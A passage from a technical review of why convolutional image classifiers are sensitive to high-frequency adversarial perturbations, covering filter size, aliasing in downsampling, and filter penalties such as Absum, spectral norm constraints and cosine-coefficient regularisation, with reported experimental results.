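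The difference turns out to be large. In a fully connected network of any depth, gradient descent finds the separating $\beta$ with the smallest Euclidean length. In a network of $L$ layers, of which all but the last are convolutions with filters as wide as the image, it moves towards a solution of

$$\min_\beta \|\hat\beta\|_{2/L} \quad\text{such that}\quad y_n\langle\beta, x_n\rangle \ge 1 \text{ for every training image } x_n,$$

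where $y_n$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and $\|z\|_p = (\sum_i |z_i|^p)^{1/p}$. This quantity is small when $\hat\beta$ has only a few non-zero frequencies.

The reason is that gradient descent on this kind of loss favours small weights. To give $\beta$ a strength $b$ at one frequency, the layers need responses that multiply to $b$. The sum of squared weights is smallest when each of the $L$ layers contributes $b^{1/L}$, which gives a total of $L\,b^{2/L}$. A $\beta$ with strength 1 at one frequency has the same Euclidean length as a $\beta$ with strength ½ at each of four frequencies, so in a fully connected network gradient descent favours neither. In a convolutional network, the spread-out $\beta$ needs a sum of squared weights that is twice as large with two layers and 2.8 times as large with four.

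The theorem applies only when the classes are separable, training drives the loss to zero, and the weights settle into a fixed direction. With more than two layers, it guarantees only a stationary point of the problem, which may not be the minimum. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, lists the result under linear networks. The bias is towards few frequencies, whether high or low. Gunasekar and colleagues left open what happens with filters narrower than the image, which are the ones used in practice.

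### Small filters cannot be selective

Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) address that case in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*. An earlier version, by Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), was titled *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*. Their argument rests on the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, by which a filter confined to a small area cannot also be confined to a narrow range of frequencies.

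In a single row of pixels, a filter with $k$ neighbouring weights can completely block at most $k-1$ frequencies, because its response is a polynomial of degree at most $k-1$ in $e^{-i\omega}$. If the row has 32 pixels, a filter with three weights must therefore respond to at least 30 of the 32 frequencies, while a filter as wide as the row can block 31 of them. A network with wide filters can thus select the few frequencies it needs, whereas one with small filters lets nearly all of them through.

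Caro and colleagues turn this into a theorem for linear networks: reducing the size of the filters concentrates more of the energy of $\hat\beta$ in high frequencies. The theorem needs the qualification "all else being equal", which appears in the 2020 version, because some small filters smooth and some large ones do not. The uncertainty principle also prevents a small filter from keeping only high frequencies, just as it prevents one from keeping only low frequencies, so it predicts a flatter spectrum rather than one concentrated in high frequencies. Still, a flat spectrum counts as "mostly high-frequency" on a two-dimensional grid, and it looks more so when compared with the spectra of photographs.

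The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, since they include networks with ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero. Caro and colleagues trained networks with one or three hidden layers, comparing ordinary small filters, filters as wide as the image, and a "locally connected" design, which has small filters with separate weights at every position. For each design, they measured the frequency below which half of the energy lies, both in the learned weights and in the adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with a hundred classes) and SVHN, this frequency was highest for ordinary small filters. The locally connected networks had small filters too, so the effect also depended on sharing weights across the image.

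In experiments on greyscale CIFAR-10 with filter widths from 3 to 32 pixels, wider filters had a smaller share of high-frequency energy in their learned weights. This effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one.

In one experiment, they generated a random pattern for each class, limited to a narrow ring of frequencies, and added it to every training and test image of that class. A network could then classify the images from the pattern alone. They made the high-frequency pattern a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one, because photographs have so little energy at high frequencies. The networks were linear, and without an added pattern they all had an accuracy of about 40%.

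| Linear network | No clue | Low-frequency clue | Middle-frequency clue | High-frequency clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shared filters, 1 layer | 41.8% | 100% | 49.99% | 53.60% |
| Small shared filters, 3 layers | 42.5% | 100% | 94.17% | 98.47% |
| Full-image filters, 1 layer | 39.8% | 100% | 41.03% | 41.38% |
| Full-image filters, 3 layers | 40.1% | 100% | 39.80% | 40.97% |
| Small separate filters, 3 layers | 42.2% | 100% | 47.36% | 54.73% |

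With three layers, the network with small shared filters learned to use the high-frequency clue almost every time, while the network with full-image filters never did. A linear network with a fully connected last layer can compute any weighted sum of the pixels, so both could have used the clue, and the difference came only from training.

The evidence from hidden clues is less direct for nonlinear networks. Ortega Caro and colleagues spread a clue across randomly chosen frequencies, and accuracy rose from 57% to as much as 99% with small shared filters, from 52% to 87% with full-image filters, and from 49% to 60% in a fully connected network. This shows that nonlinear CNNs are also good at picking up clues made of waves, but not that they are especially sensitive to high frequencies. The theorems about single waves, few frequencies and filter size apply only to linear networks.

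In the 2020 version, Ortega Caro and colleagues also tested small vision transformers, whose patch embedding applies the same weights to every patch. When they gave each patch its own weights, the perturbations moved to lower frequencies, which fits the result for locally connected networks. The 2024 version adds a comparison of transformers and CNNs on ImageNet.

The worst result for a defender, though, is in the supplement to the 2020 version. PGD fooled every design at least 99.7% of the time, including the fully connected networks, the networks with full-image filters and the transformers. According to the abstract, avoiding small convolutions reduces the high-frequency bias "but not the overall susceptibility to attacks". The filters influence which frequencies an attack uses but do not seem to affect whether it works.

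The link between weights and perturbations is also weaker than the theory suggests. The theory predicts that perturbations for linear models are proportional to $\beta$, but the measured rank correlation between the two spectra was only 0.24 to 0.35 for linear models, and 0.28 to 0.50 for nonlinear ones. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute this to attacks needing only some of the features that a network has learned. The sign step in PGD probably also contributes, because it distorts the spectrum.

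### How downsampling disguises fine detail

Suppose an attacker adds the alternating pattern $+2, -2, +2, \dots$ to a row of grey pixels with brightness 100:

$$102,\ 98,\ 102,\ 98,\ 102,\ 98,\ \dots$$

If a network keeps every second pixel, starting with the first, the result is

$$102,\ 102,\ 102,\ \dots$$

Discarding pixels has turned the alternating pattern, the highest frequency the row can hold, into a uniform increase in brightness. This effect is called aliasing, and no later layer can distinguish the result from a real increase in brightness. Blurring the row before discarding pixels prevents it. The filter $[1,2,1]/4$ removes the alternating pattern and restores the row to 100, 100, 100, so the shorter row has the correct brightness.

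By the sampling theorem, samples represent a signal faithfully only if the signal has no frequencies at or above half the sampling rate. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, 2022) examines which parts of a CNN violate this condition. Batch normalisation and convolutions that keep every position do not, but striding, max pooling and ReLU do. Striding keeps only every second output of a layer, and max pooling replaces each small block with its largest value. ReLU keeps every position but creates new high frequencies by putting sharp corners into a smooth signal.

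Aliasing also helps an attacker. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba describe a toy system that computes differences between neighbouring pixels and then keeps only even rows and columns. The attacker changes the output through the pixels that the system keeps, and uses the discarded pixels to make the change harder to see. Tsuzuku and Sato similarly show that linear layers with a stride are most sensitive to mixtures of the waves that look alike after downsampling.

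In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, Grabinski, Jung and colleagues summarise earlier work in which adversarially trained networks had less aliasing in their downsampling layers than ordinary ones. This first evidence from real networks was a correlation and does not show that aliasing makes networks vulnerable, since adversarial training could reduce both separately. A better test is to remove the aliasing and see whether the network becomes more robust.

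FrequencyLowCut pooling removes all the frequencies that would alias when it downsamples. The layer computes the Fourier transform of each channel, keeps the lower half of the frequencies in each direction, and transforms back to get a channel of half the width and height. In a network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 7.2% to 10.0% at 1/255, and from 6.7% to 11.3% at a Euclidean budget of 0.5. Accuracy on clean images fell from 95.1% to 94.7%. Grabinski and colleagues call these changes marginal and say they expected no more from removing aliasing alone.

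The gain was much larger when the pooling was combined with a low-compute form of adversarial training based on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack with a single large step. This training often collapses, meaning that the network becomes robust to FGSM but loses all its robustness to stronger attacks. Grabinski and colleagues saw aliasing increase at the same time as the collapse. FrequencyLowCut pooling raised their network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 0% to 36.7%. Two earlier methods that blur before downsampling did not prevent the collapse. On CIFAR-100, where the ordinary network did not collapse, the new pooling raised robust accuracy less, from 11.1% to 15.4%.

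Blocking the high-frequency route with the new pooling made attacks harder in this case, but it also changed the perturbations. AutoAttack produced high-frequency patterns against the FGSM-trained network with ordinary pooling, but changed the overall structure of the image against the network with the new pooling.

A sharp frequency cutoff creates faint ripples around edges. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, reduce these by fading out the high frequencies gradually before the cut. Without adversarial training, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under APGD, an improved version of PGD used in AutoAttack, rose by about two to three points for three networks and fell by just under one point for a fourth. On ImageNet, at a budget of only 1/255, it rose from almost zero to between 0.3% and 1.3%. The same ImageNet networks were much more accurate under ordinary corruptions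 such as noise and blur. For a ResNet-50, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 40.8% to 50.8%, but the ordinary network came pretrained from a public library, so differences in training may account for some of the gain.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba are more optimistic. They report that reducing aliasing makes ordinary networks more robust to single-step attacks, and to PGD at small budgets. Blurring alone was not enough, so they also changed ReLU to let at least 60% of the values in each channel pass through unchanged apart from a constant shift. That change makes the network more nearly linear, which could affect robustness for reasons unrelated to aliasing.

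### How the causes combine

Two experiments together show that neither the data nor the filters can be the only cause. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues flipped the frequency spectrum of the images without changing the network design, and the band of frequencies where the network was vulnerable moved. The adversarial perturbations also moved to different frequencies when Caro and colleagues changed the filters but kept the images the same.

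MNIST digits contain little useful fine detail, and Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference on this dataset between the spectra of perturbations against different network designs. Small shared filters therefore seem to make a network quick to use high-frequency detail only when that detail helps with the task. This would also explain why CNNs with small filters can be most vulnerable at low and middle frequencies on ImageNet, where networks need fine detail less. Downsampling increases the sensitivity by turning any remaining fine detail into patterns that later layers cannot distinguish from real ones.

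Filters are therefore one cause of the sensitivity on datasets such as CIFAR-10, and the one that a designer can most easily change.

### What a filter penalty could achieve

Insofar as the data are to blame, a penalty works against the training loss. The network still gains accuracy by using fine detail, so it has a reason to recover whatever the penalty suppresses. It has the means as well. Take two smoothing filters, $[1,2,1]/4$ and $[1,1,1]/3$, and let the next layer subtract the output of one from the output of the other:

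$$\frac{[1,2,1]}{4} - \frac{[1,1,1]}{3} = \frac{[-1,2,-1]}{12}.$$

The result is the earlier comparing filter at a third of its strength. Neither original filter looks high-frequency by itself, and the subtraction needs only one weight per channel, which has no spatial frequency to penalise. ReLU does not prevent this, since both smoothed signals are positive when the pixels are. However, accuracy falls only slightly after training on smoothed images, which suggests that a network could perform nearly as well without much of the detail, if the penalty could stop it from using that detail.

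If small filters cause the sensitivity, a penalty on them targets the cause, but imprecisely. A 3×3 filter can be made to favour low frequencies, but it cannot block a whole band. The filter $[1,2,1]/4$ removes the highest-frequency wave but only halves the amplitude of a wave four pixels long. Ten successive layers of this filter would reduce the longer wave to about a thousandth of its amplitude, so a penalty on many layers could in principle do far more than a penalty on one. But this calculation ignores the nonlinear functions, which create new high frequencies after every layer. Wang and colleagues, who also tried smoothing the filters of trained networks directly, warn that the link between smooth filters and image frequencies is clear only in the first layer. Even a penalty that fully suppressed high frequencies might only shift the attacks to lower ones, as happened with the designs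 that PGD fooled every time.

A penalty on high frequencies would reduce aliasing in some layers but not others. A strided convolution filters before discarding pixels, so a smooth filter there supplies the missing blur. Max pooling has no filter between taking the maximum and discarding positions, so a penalty cannot affect that step. The gain in robustness would be modest in any case. FrequencyLowCut pooling removes aliasing from downsampling entirely, which no filter penalty can do, but without adversarial training it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about three percentage points at 1/255.

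## Early penalties on filter weights

Researchers had restrained convolution weights in several ways before Lukasik and colleagues penalised the cosine coefficients of filters, but the usual methods do not specifically target high frequencies. Weight decay adds the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, and L1 regularisation adds the sum of their absolute values. The spectral norm constraint limits the largest frequency response. Absum, a method from 2019, penalises the absolute value of the sum of a filter's weights.

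Two filters show how these quantities relate to frequency. The smoothing filter $[1,2,1]/4$ removes the alternating pattern, while the comparing filter $[-1,2,-1]/4$ passes it at full strength.

| Method | Quantity it restrains | $[1,2,1]/4$ | $[-1,2,-1]/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Sum of squared weights | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| L1 | Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 |
| Spectral norm constraint | Largest frequency response | 1 | 1 |
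| Absum | Absolute value of the sum | 1 | 0 |

The first three quantities are the same for both filters. Absum is zero for the comparing filter, which a defence against high-frequency perturbations should discourage.

### The spectral norm constraint

A cap on the largest frequency response limits how much a layer can amplify any wave. Real layers have many channels, and Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, showed how to compute the exact limit for them. Suppose the layer has $m$ input and $m$ output channels and works on an $n \times n$ grid. For each frequency $(u,v)$, put the responses of all $m^2$ filters into a matrix $P^{(u,v)}$, with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. The singular values of these $n^2$ small matrices are together the singular values of the whole layer, and the constraint is

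$$\max_{u,v}\,\big\|P^{(u,v)}\big\|_2 \le c,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest singular value and $c$ is the chosen cap.

The argument for robustness is that if each of $L$ layers lengthens a change to its input by a factor of at most $c$, and ReLU never lengthens it, the whole stack lengthens it by at most $c^L$. Batch normalisation weakens this argument because it rescales each channel and can restore the strength that the cap took away, though it cannot undo the cap's flattening of the response. Sedghi and colleagues were mainly interested in stable training and accuracy on new images, and their constraint reduced the test error of a CIFAR-10 network from 6.2% to 5.3%.

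To enforce the cap, training pauses from time to time to compute the singular values at every frequency, replace those above $c$ with $c$, and transform the result back to filter weights. Computing the singular values takes time proportional to $n^2m^2(m + \log n)$, compared with $n^6m^3$ if the whole layer is written out as one matrix. Convolving one image with $k \times k$ filters takes time proportional to $n^2m^2k^2$, so with 64 channels, a 32×32 grid and 3×3 filters, computing the singular values takes about eight times as long as the convolution, ignoring constant factors.

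A small filter also cannot always reproduce a clipped response exactly. Suppose we cap the comparing filter's response, $(1-\cos\omega)/2$, at ½. The response exceeds the cap for every wave shorter than four pixels, and clipping it there leaves a sharp corner that no three-weight filter can reproduce. Keeping only the middle three weights of the exact solution gives about $[-0.125,\ 0.341,\ -0.125]$. This filter's response to the fastest wave is 0.59, which is still above the cap. It also lets through 9% of a uniform shift in brightness, which the original filter removed completely.

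Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, give an even simpler example, a 1×1 filter, which scales every frequency equally, so capping its response at one frequency changes its response at all the others. They also note that the method of Sedghi and colleagues is exact only for layers with circular padding and a stride of 1, and that its error can be large for other layers. Their method uses automatic differentiation to find the largest singular value of the actual layer, and shrinks only that value, once every 100 training steps. When they tested several methods on a small network with four combinations of filter size, padding and stride, only theirs reached the target value in all four. They report gains in accuracy and adversarial robustness over earlier methods.

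### How Absum works

Kanai, Ida and colleagues (2019), in *Absum*, wanted a defence against Tsuzuku and Sato's single-wave attack. They found that the spectral norm constraint already helped but was slow, so they looked for a faster substitute.

L1 regularisation was the obvious candidate, because a filter's response at any frequency is at most the sum of its absolute weights. That sum is also the filter's largest possible output for inputs between $-1$ and $1$, reached when the input is $1$ wherever the weight is positive and $-1$ wherever it is negative. But a strong L1 penalty pushes every weight towards zero, so the network can no longer fit its training data.

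Kanai and colleagues argued that L1 is too cautious. Most convolutions in a CNN receive their input from a ReLU, which never outputs a negative number, so the worst-case input with its $-1$s cannot occur. They replaced it with an input of all ones, for which the output of a filter $K$ has the size

$$g(K) = \Big|\sum_{l,m} k_{l,m}\Big|.$$

Absum adds $\lambda\, g(K)$ to the training loss for every filter $K$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. This penalty is much looser than L1. For a 3×3 filter, the L1 penalty is zero only when all nine weights are zero, whereas the Absum penalty is zero whenever the weights sum to zero, which leaves eight degrees of freedom.

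The absolute value has a kink at zero, where it has no gradient, so Kanai and colleagues use a proximal update. After each ordinary gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, the procedure computes the sum $s$ of the $h^2$ weights in each filter and changes every weight $k$ in that filter by the same amount:

$$k \leftarrow \begin{cases} k - \eta\lambda & \text{if } s > h^2\eta\lambda,\\ k - s/h^2 & \text{if } |s| \le h^2\eta\lambda,\\ k + \eta\lambda & \text{if } s < -h^2\eta\lambda.\end{cases}$$

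Each step shrinks a large sum slightly and sets a small one to zero. This takes about as much computation as weight decay, regardless of image size. In a test on 32×32 images with a ResNet-18, Absum was about ten times faster than the spectral norm constraint, partly because Kanai and colleagues ran the constraint's transforms in a library that is hard to parallelise.

### The penalty falls on the wrong frequency

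The sum of a filter's weights is its response at frequency zero. Absum penalises the size of this sum, so it discourages a filter only from passing uniform brightness.

Applying the update to the smoothing filter shows what this can do. In a single row the filter has three weights, so 3 takes the place of $h^2$. With $\eta\lambda = 0.1$ and no gradient steps in between, the weights go through

$$[0.25, 0.5, 0.25] \to [0.15, 0.4, 0.15] \to [0.05, 0.3, 0.05] \to [-0.05, 0.2, -0.05] \to [-0.083, 0.167, -0.083].$$

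The last filter is $[-1,2,-1]/12$, a weaker copy of the comparing filter. It passes a third of the fastest wave, which the original smoothing filter removed. In real training the loss counteracts this change, so not every filter will end up like this, but nothing in the penalty prevents it.

The ReLU argument does not solve the problem, because a perturbation can be negative even when the inputs are non-negative. An attacker who lowers a value from 5 to 4 has added $-1$, and because convolution is linear, the change in the output depends only on the change in the input. Even among non-negative inputs, all ones is not the worst case, since the comparing filter outputs zero for $(1,1,1)$ but ½ for $(0,1,0)$. Unlike L1, Absum does not give an upper limit on the filter's output.

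Yet Absum did protect networks against single waves, including high-frequency ones. ReLU may be the reason, though not in the way Kanai and colleagues propose. If the pattern $+\varepsilon, -\varepsilon, +\varepsilon, -\varepsilon$ reaches a ReLU, the output is $\varepsilon, 0, \varepsilon, 0$, a uniform shift of $\varepsilon/2$ plus an alternating pattern of size $\varepsilon/2$. A filter whose weights sum to zero removes the uniform shift. Downsampling can also turn a high-frequency wave into a uniform shift, which the same filter would remove. Absum may therefore block high-frequency perturbations after the network has converted them into low-frequency ones. This conjecture appears to be untested.

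### What Absum achieved

Kanai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each penalty. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test images | No penalty | Weight decay | L1 | Absum | Spectral norm constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.5 | 94.7 | 93.4 | 89.7 | 88.4 |
| Most harmful single wave, 10/255 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 | 53.9 | 74.0 |
| Fine detail removed | 47.5 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 64.5 | 82.1 |
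| Only fine detail kept | 28.2 | 19.9 | 20.4 | 28.8 | 12.9 |
| PGD built on another network, 4/255 | 15.9 | 18.5 | 15.7 | 26.3 | 48.9 |
| PGD built on the network itself, 4/255 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 13.4 |

They chose each penalty's strength to give the highest average accuracy against single waves, except in the last row, where they retuned it for PGD. Every figure comes from a single training run.

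Absum and the spectral norm constraint both greatly improve robustness to single waves, but they lower ordinary accuracy by four or five points. The two rows on fine detail show that they work differently. The constrained network barely relies on fine detail and classifies poorly from it alone. The Absum network also relies on fine detail less than the unpenalised network does, but it classifies images from fine detail alone just as well, as one would expect from a penalty that leaves high-frequency responses untouched.

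The spectra of PGD perturbations are consistent with this. In their introduction, Kanai and colleagues say that perturbations against networks trained with either the spectral norm constraint or Absum contain little high-frequency energy. In their results section, they report more precisely that the perturbations were strongly low-frequency for the spectral norm constraint but favoured no part of the spectrum for Absum. A perturbation with an even spectrum is still mostly high-frequency, but Absum did reduce the bias towards high frequencies that perturbations had under weight decay and L1.

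The spectral norm constraint produced the strongest low-frequency bias, even though it treats all frequencies alike. This is probably because fine detail in photographs is faint. A network has to amplify that detail to use it, and a cap on amplification makes this harder.

These results show robustness only if they hold under an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with the defence in mind. The single-wave test is adaptive only in a narrow sense, because the attacker can choose the frequency that harms the defended network most but nothing else. In the transferred attacks, the attacker knows the training recipe but has to build the perturbations on a substitute network. Direct PGD is properly adaptive, because a network trained with a filter penalty is still an ordinary CNN and the attacker can follow its gradients.

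Absum failed against direct PGD, with a robust accuracy of 0.3%, indistinguishable from the 0.2% without any penalty. Stronger penalties did not help, as the best value of $\lambda$ was the smallest of the nine that Kanai and colleagues tried. On MNIST, at a budget of a tenth of the brightness range, Absum reduced robust accuracy from 73.8% to 59.0%. Kanai and colleagues acknowledge that Absum alone does not protect against PGD, and conclude that sensitivity to waves does not cause every weakness in CNNs.

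The penalties that restrain every frequency did slightly better. At a perturbation size of 8/255, accuracy was 0.4% with the spectral norm constraint and 1.9% with weight decay. None of these networks was tested against AutoAttack, which might have lowered the figures further.

Kanai and colleagues also combined Absum with adversarial training and report that this combination usually gave the best results. On MNIST the gain was clear, from 84.9% to 90.8% at the largest budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy was 49.4% with Absum, 49.4% with weight decay, 49.5% with L1 and 48.8% with no added penalty. Each CIFAR-10 figure comes from a single run, so these differences mean very little.

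A later control experiment by Lukasik and colleagues gives further reason to doubt Absum. They penalised mainly the lowest cosine coefficient, which is proportional to the sum of the weights, and AutoAttack accuracy at 1/255 fell from 10.7% to between 3.3% and 6.2%, depending on the strength of the penalty.

### Smoothing the filters of a finished network

Wang and colleagues went after high frequencies more directly. They had noticed that the first-layer filters of an adversarially trained network were smoother than those of an ordinary one, with neighbouring weights closer in value. So they took trained networks and smoothed the first-layer filters, without any further training. Each weight gains a fraction $\rho$ of the sum of its eight neighbours:

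$$w_{i,j} \leftarrow w_{i,j} + \rho \sum_{(h,k)\in\mathcal N(i,j)} w_{h,k}.$$

At the border of the filter, copies of the edge weights stand in for the missing neighbours.

On a 3×3 filter, this rule rescales each of the nine cosine patterns separately. With $\rho = 1$, it removes the high-frequency patterns, meaning the five that vary fastest in at least one direction, and multiplies the flat pattern by nine. The filter then responds nine times as strongly to broad shading, but the later layers were trained on the original strength.

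Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.6% to 63.1% at $\rho = 1$. Under PGD at 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, a weak result given that guessing would give 10%. Accuracy was still 7.8% when the budget was three times as large, which is suspicious because a much larger budget should do far more damage. When it doesn't, the attack's optimisation has often got stuck. Smoothing an adversarially trained network lowered its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 40.3% to 33.7% and improved it only at larger budgets. Wang and colleagues conclude that robust models tend to have smooth filters but that smooth filters do not always make a model robust.

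Lukasik and colleagues tried to replicate the gain and could not. Their tests on CIFAR-10 averaged five runs and used a budget of 1/255.

| Network | Filters | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Ordinary | 94.29% | 53.04% | 37.49% | 73.38% |
| ResNet-9 | Smoothed | 87.62% | 42.41% | 29.16% | 32.85% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Ordinary | 90.38% | 54.05% | 45.51% | 68.09% |
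| EfficientNet-B0 | Smoothed | 79.96% | 43.85% | 37.34% | 22.80% |

Smoothing made both networks worse on every measure. Lukasik and colleagues wrote to the original researchers and received no reply.

The two sets of results do not quite contradict each other. Wang and colleagues tested no budget below 8/255, and at 8/255 an ordinary network has almost no accuracy left. At 1/255 it still has plenty, so the loss of ordinary accuracy from smoothing fully affects the comparison. But native robustness is supposed to help at small budgets, and AutoAttack is the stronger test, so the replication deserves more weight.

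Lukasik and colleagues also doubt the observation that inspired the method. They say that modern networks trained against per-pixel attacks mostly learn first-layer filters that act as thresholds and are hardly smooth.

### Learned frequency masks

*Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization* (Guo and Ouyang, 2020) describes a network that learns which frequencies to remove. Its layers carry out convolution in the frequency domain, multiplying the Fourier transform of the input by that of the filter. Each layer then multiplies the product by a mask of zeros and ones, which deletes some frequencies and leaves the rest unchanged.

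A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so the network also stores a real-valued version of it. The forward pass uses the rounded mask. The backward pass computes a gradient as if there had been no rounding, applies it to the stored values, and clips them to the range 0 to 1. The values start at around 0.8, so nearly every frequency gets through at first.

The mask overcomes a limitation of penalties on filter weights, though it is not strictly such a penalty itself. It can block a whole band of frequencies, which a 3×3 filter cannot do. The masked layer behaves like a layer with filters as wide as the image.

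The masks in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 removed 69% of the frequencies in one of the first layers and less than 2% in the last. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 93.5% to 94.1%. It also rose from 50.4% to 57.3% on images with impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values, from 85.1% to 86.8% on images with fog, and from 70.9% to 73.4% on images with reduced contrast. Fog and low contrast mostly affect low frequencies, so the masks probably did more than remove fine detail. Guo and Ouyang report how many frequencies each layer dropped, but not which ones.

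The abstract lists defence against adversarial perturbations as the method's first benefit, but the paper reports no adversarial attacks. In the table of corruption results, the rows for adversarial training and Gaussian noise are empty. The paper therefore provides no evidence about adversarial robustness, although the idea of learned masks may still be good.

### Weight decay as a frequency penalty

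Weight decay is so common that many "unregularised" baselines in this literature include it. Lukasik and colleagues, for instance, trained all their CIFAR-10 networks with it. If weight decay already suppressed high frequencies, a penalty designed to do so would have less effect.

The formula itself gives no reason to expect this. For a filter $g$ on a row of $N$ pixels,

$$\sum_j g(j)^2 = \frac1N\sum_k |\hat g(k)|^2,$$

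so weight decay penalises the average squared response and gives every frequency the same importance. Any preference for low frequencies has to come from the training loss, which may defend the weights that detect broad shapes more strongly than those that detect fine detail.

Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, measured the result in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Lu took the Fourier transform of the filters, added up the energy $E$ in the higher frequencies before and after training, and computed

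$$\frac{E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{after}}}{E_{\text{before}}}.$$

The score was $-4.46$ with no regularisation, $-1.40$ with weight decay and $-1.60$ with dropout, which switches off random units during training. High-frequency energy therefore grew to about 5.5 times its initial value without regularisation, but only to 2.4 times with weight decay. Accuracy was 92.0% without regularisation and 94.5% with weight decay.

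This score cannot support Lu's conclusion that weight decay is a strict low-pass filter. It leaves out low-frequency energy, so a penalty that shrank the whole filter evenly would score just as well. Comparing high with low frequencies would have shown whether the conclusion was right.

Better evidence comes from a separate test, in which Lu trained a small fully connected network to reproduce a sum of three sine waves. With moderate weight decay, the share of variance explained fell by 3% for the slowest wave, 43% for the middle one and 34% for the fastest. Weight decay clearly favoured slow waves, but these are frequencies in the function the network computes, not in an image.

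In Lu's image tests, the network with weight decay was more than six points more accurate on low-resolution images, but lost accuracy faster when Lu added Gaussian noise. Lu ran no adversarial attacks. The figures from Kanai and colleagues suggest that weight decay has a mild effect at most. It made their network slightly less dependent on fine detail, but the perturbations that fooled the network were still biased towards high frequencies. A standard baseline with weight decay therefore still has plenty of high-frequency sensitivity that a more selective penalty could remove.

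## Penalising the cosine coefficients of filters

Lukasik and colleagues penalise the frequencies that Absum and weight decay miss. During training, they write each filter as a weighted sum of cosine patterns and add the size of the weights on the fastest-varying patterns to the loss. Their tests are the most thorough of any filter penalty. They used six datasets, ran AutoAttack on most of the networks, and trained some networks with the opposite penalty as a control.

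### The filters that adversarial training produces

They first averaged the magnitudes of the filters' cosine coefficients in each layer of ordinary networks. In two CNNs trained on ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, the early layers used all frequencies about equally or favoured high ones, while the deeper layers clearly favoured low ones.

They then trained an EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-10, once normally and once adversarially, and tracked the filters' cosine coefficients over 120 epochs. Under adversarial training, low frequencies soon dominated the first few layers, while the deeper layers of the two networks looked much the same. The penalty is meant to produce this shift in the early layers without using attacks in training.

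However, the shift might be a side effect of adversarial training rather than the reason it works. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, compared the 3×3 filters of 71 public adversarially trained models with those of normally trained models of the same designs. The robust models had more diverse, less sparse and more orthogonal filters, with the largest differences in the first layer and the deepest ones. These properties are not frequencies, so the results don't contradict the shift, but adversarial training evidently changes much more than the spectrum of the early layers. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, attribute the poor accuracy of adversarially trained models on unaltered images to their heavy reliance on low frequencies. According to Lukasik and colleagues,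 the method in that paper amplifies high frequencies during adversarial training and makes the models more robust.

Lukasik and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, which concerns shapes. The simplest shape in one dimension is a rectangular pulse, a run of $2M+1$ bright pixels on a dark row. They show that its cosine coefficient at frequency $k$, in a row of length $N$, is approximately

$$(2M+1)\,\frac{\sin(a k)}{a k}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k}{2N}\right), \qquad a = \frac{\pi}{N}\left(M+\tfrac12\right),$$

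which tends to shrink as $k$ grows. A network that recognises shapes, they argue, should therefore have filters whose coefficients also shrink with frequency. But the derivation is about the spectrum of an image, and a filter that detects a shape need not look like one. An edge detector finds the outline of the pulse very well and has no flat component at all.

### Nine patterns and two ways to learn them

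For a row of three weights, the cosine patterns are

$$p_0 = \tfrac13(1,1,1), \qquad p_1 = \tfrac12(1,0,-1), \qquad p_2 = \tfrac14(1,-2,1),$$

scaled so that the absolute weights of each sum to 1. The pattern $p_0$ averages, $p_1$ measures a slope, and $p_2$ is the comparing filter with its sign reversed. Multiplying a column $p_i$ by a row $p_j$ gives the 3×3 pattern $V_{i,j}$, so a filter with coefficients $C_{i,j}$ is

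$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{i,j}\,V_{i,j}.$$

The network learns the nine coefficients $C_{i,j}$ instead of the nine weights. It can build $W$ from the coefficients and convolve as usual, which Lukasik and colleagues call weight decomposition. In signal decomposition, it instead convolves every input channel with all nine fixed patterns and sums the results, weighted by the coefficients. Both methods give the same output because convolution is linear.

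Signal decomposition is much slower than weight decomposition. On a ResNet-20, a 20-layer CNN designed for CIFAR-10, a training step took 24.7 milliseconds with ordinary convolutions, 24.9 with weight decomposition and 51.9 with signal decomposition. Signal decomposition also processed images about four and a half times more slowly and needed 19% more stored parameters, though none of the extra parameters were learnable.

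Training the cosine coefficients instead of the filter weights changes how the network learns, even without a penalty. In plain gradient descent, each pattern's share of the filter changes at a rate proportional to the pattern's squared Euclidean length, which is 1/9 for the flat pattern $V_{0,0}$ and 1/4 for $V_{1,1}$. The decomposed network therefore adjusts $V_{1,1}$ more than twice as readily as $V_{0,0}$, whereas an ordinary CNN adjusts both at the same rate. The effect on robustness was usually small, but for EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy at 1/255 fell from 45.5% to 40.8% with weight decomposition and to 43.4% with signal decomposition, a loss the penalty must offset before it can improve on the ordinary network.

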